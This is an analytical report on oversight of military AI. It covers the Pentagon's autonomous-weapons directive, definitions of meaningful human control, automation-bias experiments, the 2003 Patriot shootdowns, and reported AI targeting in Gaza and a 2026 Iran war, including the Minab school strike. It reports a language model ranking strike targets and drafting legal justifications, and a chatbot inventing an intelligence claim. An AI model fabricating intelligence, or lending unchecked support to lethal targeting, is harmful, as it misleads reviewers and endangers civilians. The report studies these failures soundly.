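Decision-support software can fall outside the directive. The 2023 text excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", an exclusion the 2012 text did not list. Suppose a program at headquarters proposes 300 buildings as targets and officers approve guided-bomb strikes on 200 of them. The bombs are semi-autonomous weapons because people selected each target, but the program that proposed the buildings needs no approval under the directive.

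The same function can fall on either side of this boundary. When a computer aboard an armed drone points out potential targets to the operator, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Its designers must test it rigorously, make its interface understandable and use data sources that the relevant staff can audit. A separate server that does the same for a planning officer does not have to meet any of these requirements unless it counts as part of a weapon system.

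In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose redefining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as the software that commands one. They argue that the existing test already concerns what a system does, not what it is made of. That is persuasive for software that assigns targets to drones and orders them to attack. But their definition would not cover the program at headquarters, which can't engage anything until an officer approves. Elsewhere they would include any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would cover the headquarters program, but might also cover software that only plans fuel deliveries.

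Sending every such program to three of the department's most senior officials would probably overwhelm them. The Pentagon could instead apply the directive's rules on testing, interfaces and data to any software that proposes targets, and keep the senior review for systems that can engage targets. The question is pressing because the Pentagon announced in June, on the day of Bloomberg's report, that it would field AI tools for battle management and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described a network of AI agents that would keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision", NDTV reported. The directive would not hold the department to that promise for agents that fall outside its weapon definitions.

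### The argument over "appropriate"

American officials deliberately chose the flexible word "appropriate". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), another submission to the international talks, describes the central task as ensuring that machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It rejects a "one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" because the right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare, the setting and even the function within a weapon.

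This view has considerable merit, as the earlier contrast between a ship under missile attack and a drone above a town suggests. A commander who studies a stretch of open sea for an hour before releasing an autonomous weapon against warships there may also exercise more judgement than an operator who has three seconds to approve a strike.

Human Rights Watch replies that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The criticism about who decides goes too far, because three named officials decide on weapons that need the senior review, and other weapons go through the ordinary approval process. But the directive does leave the appropriate level unclear, because it sets no minimum of human judgement below which reviewers must refuse a weapon. An auditor with full access could find that a signature or a test was missing, but would have no fixed standard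 for finding that the officials had accepted too little human judgement.

The United States is right that the level of human judgment should vary, but it can vary above a fixed minimum. The directive already has one fixed rule: the exemption for supervised defensive weapons does not cover selecting people as targets, however urgent the attack. The Pentagon could add another, such as requiring a person to approve each attack on a human being by an autonomous weapon, unless the weapon is defending a base or ship. It would lose some flexibility in the cases where mistakes are gravest. Human Rights Watch wants to go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any that lack meaningful human control, a stricter standard discussed in the next section.

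### The update due in September 2026

The text may not stay as it is. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The deadline was therefore 3 September. The update is meant to ensure the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and to fit the memorandum's wider policy, which begins with faster adoption. (The memorandum also has clauses on suppliers, which a later section covers.)

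The order does not mention the human-judgement standard, so it neither keeps nor abolishes it. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The White House also ordered a classified annex and a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, both due within the same 90 days. The policy might cover decision-support software.

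The Pentagon does not seem to have published an update to the directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one on time without releasing it, as the Joint Staff did with the targeting doctrine, so it is uncertain whether the 2023 text is still in force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, so the committees may know more than the public does.

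Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued preparing to use more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo on a planned four-star headquarters for the military's drone efforts. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command reach initial operational capability by 1 October. Vincent does not mention a revised directive.

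## What counts as meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want meaningful human control, a stricter standard than the American one. It requires that people be able to understand an attack, limit it and answer for it. The phrase comes from Article 36, a British non-profit that scrutinises new weapons and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Article 36 (2014) presented it to delegates in Geneva, where governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland were among the early supporters of human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

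### The campaigners' definition

Article 36 (2016) argues from two premises that human control over the use of force is necessary and must be substantial. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

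The group's full phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The words "individual attacks" matter because commanders apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to each attack. If a week of hunting for targets across a province counted as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover hundreds of strikes that nobody had considered separately. Article 36 therefore argues that a machine must not move from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement. It accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it does not say how many strikes or how far apart they can be.

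Article 36 lists four elements of control. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and intelligible to its users. Second, those users need accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. Third, someone must judge and act in time, with a way to intervene if the weapon operates for a long time. Fourth, accountability must extend beyond the commander to the people who build and maintain the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2016) defines meaningful human control more briefly as control over the selection and engagement of targets.

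### Judgement, supervision and presence

Judgement is a person's assessment, while control also requires that the outcome follow from that assessment. A commander may assess a valley carefully and then launch a weapon that behaves unpredictably once it gets there. She has exercised judgement but has little control. The American standard mentions only judgement, while the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the draft under negotiation in Geneva, uses both words.

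A human on the loop exercises control by supervising the weapon, but supervision can provide little control, as with the supervisor who had ten seconds for each proposal from her twelve drones. Someone who confines a weapon tightly enough beforehand can control it without supervising it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the Geneva talks in September 2026 that references to control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase.

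The mere presence of a person guarantees even less. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, consider a weapon that selects a target and waits for approval. If the operator only rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, they regard it as effectively an autonomous weapon masquerading as a remote-controlled one. (How often operators do this is a question for the next section.)

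### Tracking and tracing

The most influential philosophical definition comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. In the military case, that process includes the weapon and its software as well as the people.

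Their first condition is tracking: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose the commander's reason for holding fire would be the presence of children. The system tracks that reason if two conditional statements are true:

- If children were present, the system would detect them and hold fire.
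- If no children were present, the system would not report any, and the attack could continue.

A good record is not enough to establish these statements, because they concern what would happen in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier learned to recognise the snow instead. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in snow. A weapon that recognised enemy tanks by the sand of the test range would have the same fault.

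The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The philosophers describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. None of them meets the condition, even though nobody has acted in bad faith. This leaves a responsibility gap, meaning a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

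Neither condition requires anyone to be close to the strike in time or space, whereas Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, requires a human decision shortly before each attack. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject legal scholar Mark Roorda's view that existing NATO targeting procedures are sufficient, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that she can.

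Tracking leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what she wants and the crime can be traced to her. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that tracking is not value neutral, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the argument that a system must respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not just the reasons they do act on. By that standard, the commander does not have meaningful control over the weapon. A court trying her would prefer the 2018 version because it keeps the blame on her. But an official deciding whether to approve the weapon needs the stricter standard, since one that allows for an intentional war crime does not protect civilians.

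The 2026 paper also notes that a system can perfectly track nearby reasons, such as its operator's instructions, while failing to track distant ones, such as its government's decisions. A drone might follow every instruction and still destroy a power station that the government had decided to spare.

### Limits that a commander can set

Tracking and tracing are hard to write into an order. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) offer a more practical approach. In their joint study, Boulanin and colleagues require users to be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and to exercise judgement and intent in each attack. Users can meet these requirements by restricting the weapon, controlling its surroundings or supervising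 it, and usually need some combination. In a short paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The ICRC (2026) explains the reason for such limits most clearly in a legal position paper dated December 2025. The law requires a human assessment, which the user of an autonomous weapon can make only before activating the weapon, when she probably does not know what it will strike. She therefore has to judge every strike it might make, across the whole area and period in which it operates, and she can do that only if the range of outcomes is small.

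A simple invented model shows how the limits reduce that range. A commander wants to send a munition against armoured vehicles. She has surveyed the area and found no civilian vehicle that its sensor could mistake for one. After the survey, lookalikes arrive at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. Over an area of *A* square kilometres and a period of *T* hours, the expected number of arrivals is

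*r* × *A* × *T*

If *r* is 0.01, a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres will encounter two lookalikes on average. A half-hour search of ten square kilometres will encounter an average of 0.05, or about one every 20 missions. Cutting the area by a factor of ten and the time by a factor of four reduces the expected number of lookalikes by a factor of 40.

**Type of target** changes *r*. If the munition attacks only vehicles that emit like a military radar, and one lookalike in 50 does so, the long search will meet an average of 0.04 lookalikes instead of two. The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The status of these objects is also more stable than that of civilian objects put to military use. A bus carrying soldiers may be a lawful target, but it becomes a civilian object again once they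 get off and it resumes its ordinary route.

The size of the **area** also affects whether the commander can survey it properly, though Article 36 notes that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a much smaller piece of land.

**Duration** matters because a survey goes out of date. The commander's intentions may change too, for example if a ceasefire begins while the munition is still searching.

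Limiting the **number of engagements** caps the damage an error can do, though it doesn't make the first strike any safer. A swarm of 30 munitions could repeat the same error 30 times before anyone noticed, while a munition with one warhead can carry out only one mistaken strike.

**The ability to intervene** lets a supervisor respond to events that the commander did not foresee, provided that the supervisor has a working link, enough time and enough attention. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee uncrewed vehicles safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Twelve drones with one payload each would need 25 people. A formula this simple can't suit every system, but it suggests that human supervision may require many people.

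Forces can also lower *r* directly, with fences, warning signs or an exclusion zone at sea. The weakness of this approach is that it relies on an estimate of *r*. If people start to flee a nearby town, the true value may rise a hundredfold within an hour, making the earlier calculation worthless.

### Four weapons

The following cases are simplified, and the figures for the munition and the drone are invented.

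| Weapon | What triggers a strike | Area and duration | Engagements | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun | A fast object approaching the ship | A few kilometres, while switched on | Many | The crew can stop it |
| Anti-vehicle mine | The weight of a vehicle | One spot, for years | One | None |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | The emissions of a military radar | 100 square kilometres, two hours | One | Recall, if the link holds |
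| Drone that loses its link | The image of a tank its operator chose | The last 20 seconds of flight | One | None |

The ship's gun passes most of the tests. Its crew know what it will fire at and can see the surrounding sea and air on their screens. Few harmless objects approach a warship at a missile's speed, so the gun tracks the crew's reason for firing, as long as the crew keep friendly aircraft away. No one could approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, and Boulanin and colleagues conclude that tighter limits on the weapon and its surroundings must make up for this. Anyone who, like Asaro, insists on a human decision just before each attack must either reject the gun or count switching it on as that decision.

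The mine is the simplest of the four weapons and is under the least meaningful human control. Its user can understand it completely and knows exactly where it is, so tracing is easy at first. But the fuse responds the same way to a tank and a lorry full of farm workers, so it fails to track the most important reason not to explode. A fence can correct this by keeping civilian vehicles out, since the fence is then part of the system. Once the fence falls down and the unit that laid the mine has gone home, very little control remains. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and says that armed forces have used them with unacceptable humanitarian consequences.

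Whether the commander has meaningful control over the loitering munition depends on where it flies. Its target satisfies the ICRC's limit. But if the enemy parks the radar beside a clinic an hour after launch, the munition will recognise the radar and not the clinic. It tracks the commander's reason for attacking but not her reason for holding back. Over empty desert that may not matter, because a strike would endanger no civilians wherever the radar stopped. Over a town, with the same settings, she could not assess all the possible strikes in advance. Article 36 asks at what point, as the area widens, a commander's knowledge of it becomes too diluted to support a legal judgement, and admits that the law alone does not settle the question.

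With the drone, a person has chosen the individual tank. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a predefined target, so losing the link does not in itself make the drone an autonomous weapon. The operator can no longer call off the attack if a bus pulls up, but a gunner cannot call back a fired shell either. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) relates control over a projectile to the time between the decision and its consequences, here a short twenty seconds, and to what could change in that time. A drone that could search for another tank after failing to find its own would need the same limits on area and time as the loitering munition. Because an enemy can jam the link, Boulanin and colleagues advise planning other controls, such as a restriction on targets or a fail-safe.

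An attack in Ukraine on 6 July 2026 falls between these last two cases. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to Asia Times, citing a New York Times report. People had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and its AI chose the exact aim point, probably the propane tanks. On this account, people made the most important choice, because they could foresee that sending an explosive drone to a petrol station would cause deaths whichever part it hit. More human control over the aim point would not have improved the choice of site.

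### Where the definitions disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over when a human must make the decision. Asaro wants a decision near the moment of each attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow it to come much earlier, and the ICRC places the legal assessment at the weapon's activation. The timing required can determine whether weapons that search for their targets are acceptable.

The meaning of "attack" causes another problem. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation, and Article 36 wants a new judgement between attacks. Read literally, the two rules together would stop a ship's gun from firing at a second missile until someone had made another decision. The ICRC avoids this by letting the user assess all the strikes beforehand, but Article 36 fears that this kind of advance judgement will be stretched until it is meaningless.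 Limiting the number of engagements per activation would partly reconcile the two positions.

They also differ on weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, even one confined to an isolated trench for five minutes. Its reason is that a soldier may surrender or be wounded within seconds, and limits on area or time do not address this. Tracking and tracing rule out such a weapon only as long as it cannot recognise surrender and injury.

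Finally, it is unclear whether strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores control as a weighted sum of five items: understanding (0.25), prediction (0.25), the ability to override (0.30), time to intervene (0.10) and later audit (0.10). If each item runs from zero to one, a system that nobody can override could still score 0.70. Article 36 asks for a sufficient level of every element, so a zero on any one would be disqualifying. The 2026 paper calls its weights illustrative and acknowledges finding no published basis for them.

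### Objections and replies

Critics have complained from the start that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until governments define the elements of control, and that it always meant "meaningful human control" to structure the debate, not settle it. That answer was fair in 2016 but is less satisfying a decade later, because the elements are now well known but still lack thresholds. The elements are no longer equally vague, though. A commander can set numerical limits on area, duration and engagements, but "sufficient understanding" is still as hard to test as "appropriate judgment".

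Another objection is that the standard would condemn weapons that armed forces have long accepted. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the ICRC does not seek to ban all autonomous weapons, and its proposed restrictions largely follow existing practice. In its position paper, the ICRC observes that forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that a person supervises almost all of them. The standard would therefore allow the ship's gun but not an unfenced anti-vehicle mine. Supporters of the standard should accept the objection in the mine's case. Many governments have already banned anti-personnel mines because of what they did to civilians, so long use does not prove that a weapon was under adequate control.

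A related objection is that control defeats the purpose of autonomy. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it seemingly paradoxical to field autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet a requirement for control, and proposes replacing control with command. But it defines control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which is narrower than Boulanin and colleagues' definition. The ship's gun can be confined to a few kilometres of sea without losing any speed. The earlier *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes that commanders prepare control directives before deploying a weapon. A directive that specified the target, area and time would be much the same as the ICRC's limits.

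The historical objection is harder to answer. Artillery crews have fired at map references for more than a century without seeing who was there, and bomber crews in the Second World War often missed by miles. If that was human control, a loitering munition may offer more of it. The advocacy group Article 36 concedes that users of existing weapons already accept uncertainty about their effects. The ICRC replies that a gunner still chooses to apply force to a specific target at a specific time and place, while the user of an autonomous weapon leaves those details to a sensor. This difference is real, but it does not show that the gunner's shell is safer for civilians. A better reply is that past practice was never the standard. Commanders often had little control over whom they killed, and the states that joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions decided that they should have more.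 The protocol forbids bombarding a whole city as if it were a single military target, and governments agreed to this in 1977 although their own air forces had done it.

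## When a person approves what an AI recommends

It is hard to tell from outside whether an operator has carefully checked a machine's calculation or merely rubber-stamped it, because the log records the same approval either way. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," as Oliverio reported.

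An approval is a decision if the person would have refused a bad recommendation. To be able to do so, she needs time to examine the recommendation, and information from outside the system that produced it. She needs competence, which includes knowing how the system tends to fail. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing that a small change in a statistical system's input can produce a very different output, and he asked for special training for targeting and intelligence staff. She also needs freedom to refuse. Even if the rules allow her to refuse, she is less free to do so in practice when she can approve with one click but must justify each refusal to an impatient colonel.

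A force could measure whether its officers meet this test by planting known mistakes among the recommendations. If the officers rejected only two of 20 planted mistakes in a month, their approval would be close to a formality, however long they spent on it. The ordinary rejection rate is less informative, because officers may approve 98% of recommendations when the software is very accurate.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong most of the time

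In a hypothetical example, a classifier screens 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are real targets. It flags 95% of the real targets (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95% of the other vehicles (its specificity).

| | Real targets | Other vehicles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 |

The share of alerts that are correct is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

About five alerts in six are wrong, because there are so many harmless vehicles that the 5% the classifier mistakes for targets far outnumber the real ones. An officer who knows only that the software is "95% accurate" will trust it much too readily. The share of correct alerts also depends on where the force uses the classifier. Half the alerts would be correct if 5% of the vehicles were real targets, and 95% would be correct on a test range where half the vehicles were tanks.

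A human in the loop can correct much of this, provided that her check is independent. Suppose she is exactly as accurate as the classifier but makes unrelated mistakes. She would approve about 90 of the 95 real targets and 25 of the 495 others, so 78% of her approvals would be right. If she instead sees only the cropped image and the classifier's label, and repeats the classifier's mistakes, she will approve all 590, and 16% of her approvals will be right.

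A reviewer can't independently check a recommendation against fresh imagery, a map and the no-strike list in 20 seconds. At that pace, one person can review 1,000 recommendations in about five and a half hours. At 30 minutes each, the same work takes 500 hours, or a ten-hour day for 50 people. If a commander has five reviewers, each working ten hours, they can spend three minutes on each recommendation. Half an hour is not a legal minimum, and a tank in open desert may need less.

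### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it is good. Either can lead an officer to kill the wrong people, by accepting a mistaken recommendation or ignoring a correct warning.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on this in a national security setting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, having registered their plan in advance. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice that they were told came from a human analyst or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who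 knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as highly competent.

The sample is large and unusually international, but the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They had no commander waiting and no queue of hundreds more cases. The experiment supports the claim that a little knowledge of AI can be worse than none, but it doesn't show how often a trained officer would approve a bad strike.

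Colin Holbrook and colleagues made the stakes feel more real in experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Participants briefly saw images of people, classified them as enemies or civilians, and then decided whether a simulated drone should fire. A robot commented on each choice. Its opinions were random, but when it disagreed, participants in the laboratory version changed their choice about two-thirds of the time. Their initial choices were right about 70% of the time and their final ones only about half the time, so the advice removed most of their advantage over guessing. The participants were untrained and had only their memory of a glimpse to check the advice against, which is close to the worst case for someone reviewing a recommendation.

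Training seems to reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy, which trains army officers, with the general public, and found the military group better calibrated in its views of AI and less susceptible to automation bias. This weakens the argument that the bias is a fixed feature of human psychology. But cadets who do well individually may do worse in an organisation under time pressure. The paper also cautions that decision-support systems carry risks beyond automation bias, since senior leaders' choices about how to organise the work may cause a failure that no operator's bias explains. It proposes laboratory experiments with whole teams, which would be closer to how forces approve targets.

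### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Trained crews have deferred to a machine in war. Patriot, an American air-defence system, can fire with or without a person approving each shot. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew believed it was heading for them.

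A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The crew had completed their training, but it had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through another battery. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. A person chose to fire, but had too little time, independent information and preparation to make a different choice likely.

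On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the software reported an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in his book *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had in effect approved the launch by giving an order they thought was only preparatory.

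The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Those procedures would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy fired few missiles. Almost everything in the sky was therefore friendly, and, as with the classifier in the invented example, even a low rate of false alarms was dangerous. Patriot's software followed rules written by engineers rather than learning from data, so the cases are not evidence about the accuracy of modern AI. They are better evidence about the operators, who would be in much the same position today.

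### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed claims about cursory approval concern Israel's war in Gaza. They come mainly from anonymous Israeli officers who spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli news sites. The Israeli military disputes the most serious claims.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. The military has said the aim is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match would be reassuring if the analysts identified each building before they saw the recommendation, but if they saw it first, they might simply have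 copied it.

In April 2024 Abraham reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI targeting. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. According to the officers, commanders approved its general use about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. From then on, reviewers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

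If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been there by mistake. Reviewing everyone would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. The officers also said that superiors kept demanding more targets, which could have made it harder to refuse a recommendation. They said that in the early weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so an error could kill many people besides the person the system had wrongly marked.

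The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules.

The two accounts are compatible on some points. A database that combines sources on suspected militants could supply the list that the officers described, and rules may require an independent examination even if reviewers spend only 20 seconds on it. The accounts conflict over whether the software scored people and whether commanders treated its output as sufficient. Six officers described the same practice, which is substantial evidence that it happened in at least some units. Their testimony is stronger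 on the review time, which they could observe, than on the error rate, which rests on a sample that nobody outside the military has seen. Even if the 10% figure is correct, it depends on who counted as a militant, and one source told Abraham that the category had sometimes been very loose.

### Maven and language models in the Iran war

The United States used AI on a large scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The main system was Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described what Maven did on 12 March. He said it combined radar signals, images and communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike a given target, and generated options for attack routes and munitions. Admiral Brad Cooper,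 who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, confirmed the use of various AI tools and said humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). If lawyers relied on these drafts, they had less independent information than the procedure assumes. A model given a record that wrongly describes a building as a naval facility can still write a competent argument for attacking it, and a lawyer who reads only that argument will find no legal error.

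It is less clear how much of the target list came from AI. Military Times cites a Washington Post report that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, while The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The two figures may count different things. Analysts had identified many Iranian sites years before the war, and ranking a known target is a smaller contribution than finding a new one.

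The best-known accuracy figures are also a poor guide to this campaign. Air Force Times reported that, in Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024, human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects, while Maven identified about 60%, and under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures measure how well software at least two years old when the war began recognised objects in images, not how often Maven was wrong about a fixed building already labelled in a database.

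*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that American forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month of the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window for reviewing the intelligence. That is plausible, but only the pace of the strikes is certain. Nobody has published the review time per target, and it can't be worked out from the pace because staff may have studied a target long before the day of the attack.

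A language model can also mislead an analyst without ranking any targets. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. An invented sentence can look exactly like a summary of a real intelligence report, so a reviewer can tell them apart only by asking for the report itself.

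### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that 157 people died, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range up to at least 168.

The Pentagon began an investigation in March and had not published its findings by 26 November, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the elections on 3 November. Washington has not formally accepted responsibility, though an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence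 almost immediately that the school had been hit. Cooper later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Most of what follows therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously, many of them to Bloomberg for an investigation published in September.

The mistake began long before the war. The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by 2017 at the latest, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the school building was still coded as military when the Defense Intelligence Agency passed the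 target to Central Command. The Washington Post (2026) likewise attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes, according to Torpey. The proposal then went to intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, legal advisers and commanders. Confidence in the military label remained high at every stage, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. After negotiations with Iran collapsed, these people had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

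Five groups of reviewers should be much safer than one only if each can find errors the others have missed. Here they all seem to have relied on the same label. Another half-hour with the same database would have left them just as confident. The extra time would have saved the school only if somebody had used it to check a recent image or search for the site online, where the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

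Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon's 2022 civilian-harm programme called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams anywhere in the department reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

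### What role AI is shown to have played

There is no evidence that AI caused the original misidentification. People compiled the record, and others failed to update it. In March, former military officials told Semafor (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*) that they blamed the people who had compiled the target data, and that the military used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites it had already identified. No published account describes an AI system ordering or launching the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, but he was giving his own assessment and cited no findings from the inquiry.

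Bloomberg's later reporting goes further than Semafor's. It says Maven recommended the site for the first day, so by this account the software helped choose what to strike and when. It also says some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

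Palantir's reply and the officials' account could both be correct. If Maven had no function for finding stale records, then it did not malfunction, and the staff misunderstood what it did and relied on it too much. This differs from the automation bias tested in the laboratory experiments, where participants follow a machine's advice against their own evidence. The staff working on Minab seem to have had no contrary evidence in front of them, and some apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that a person or a system had checked the records.

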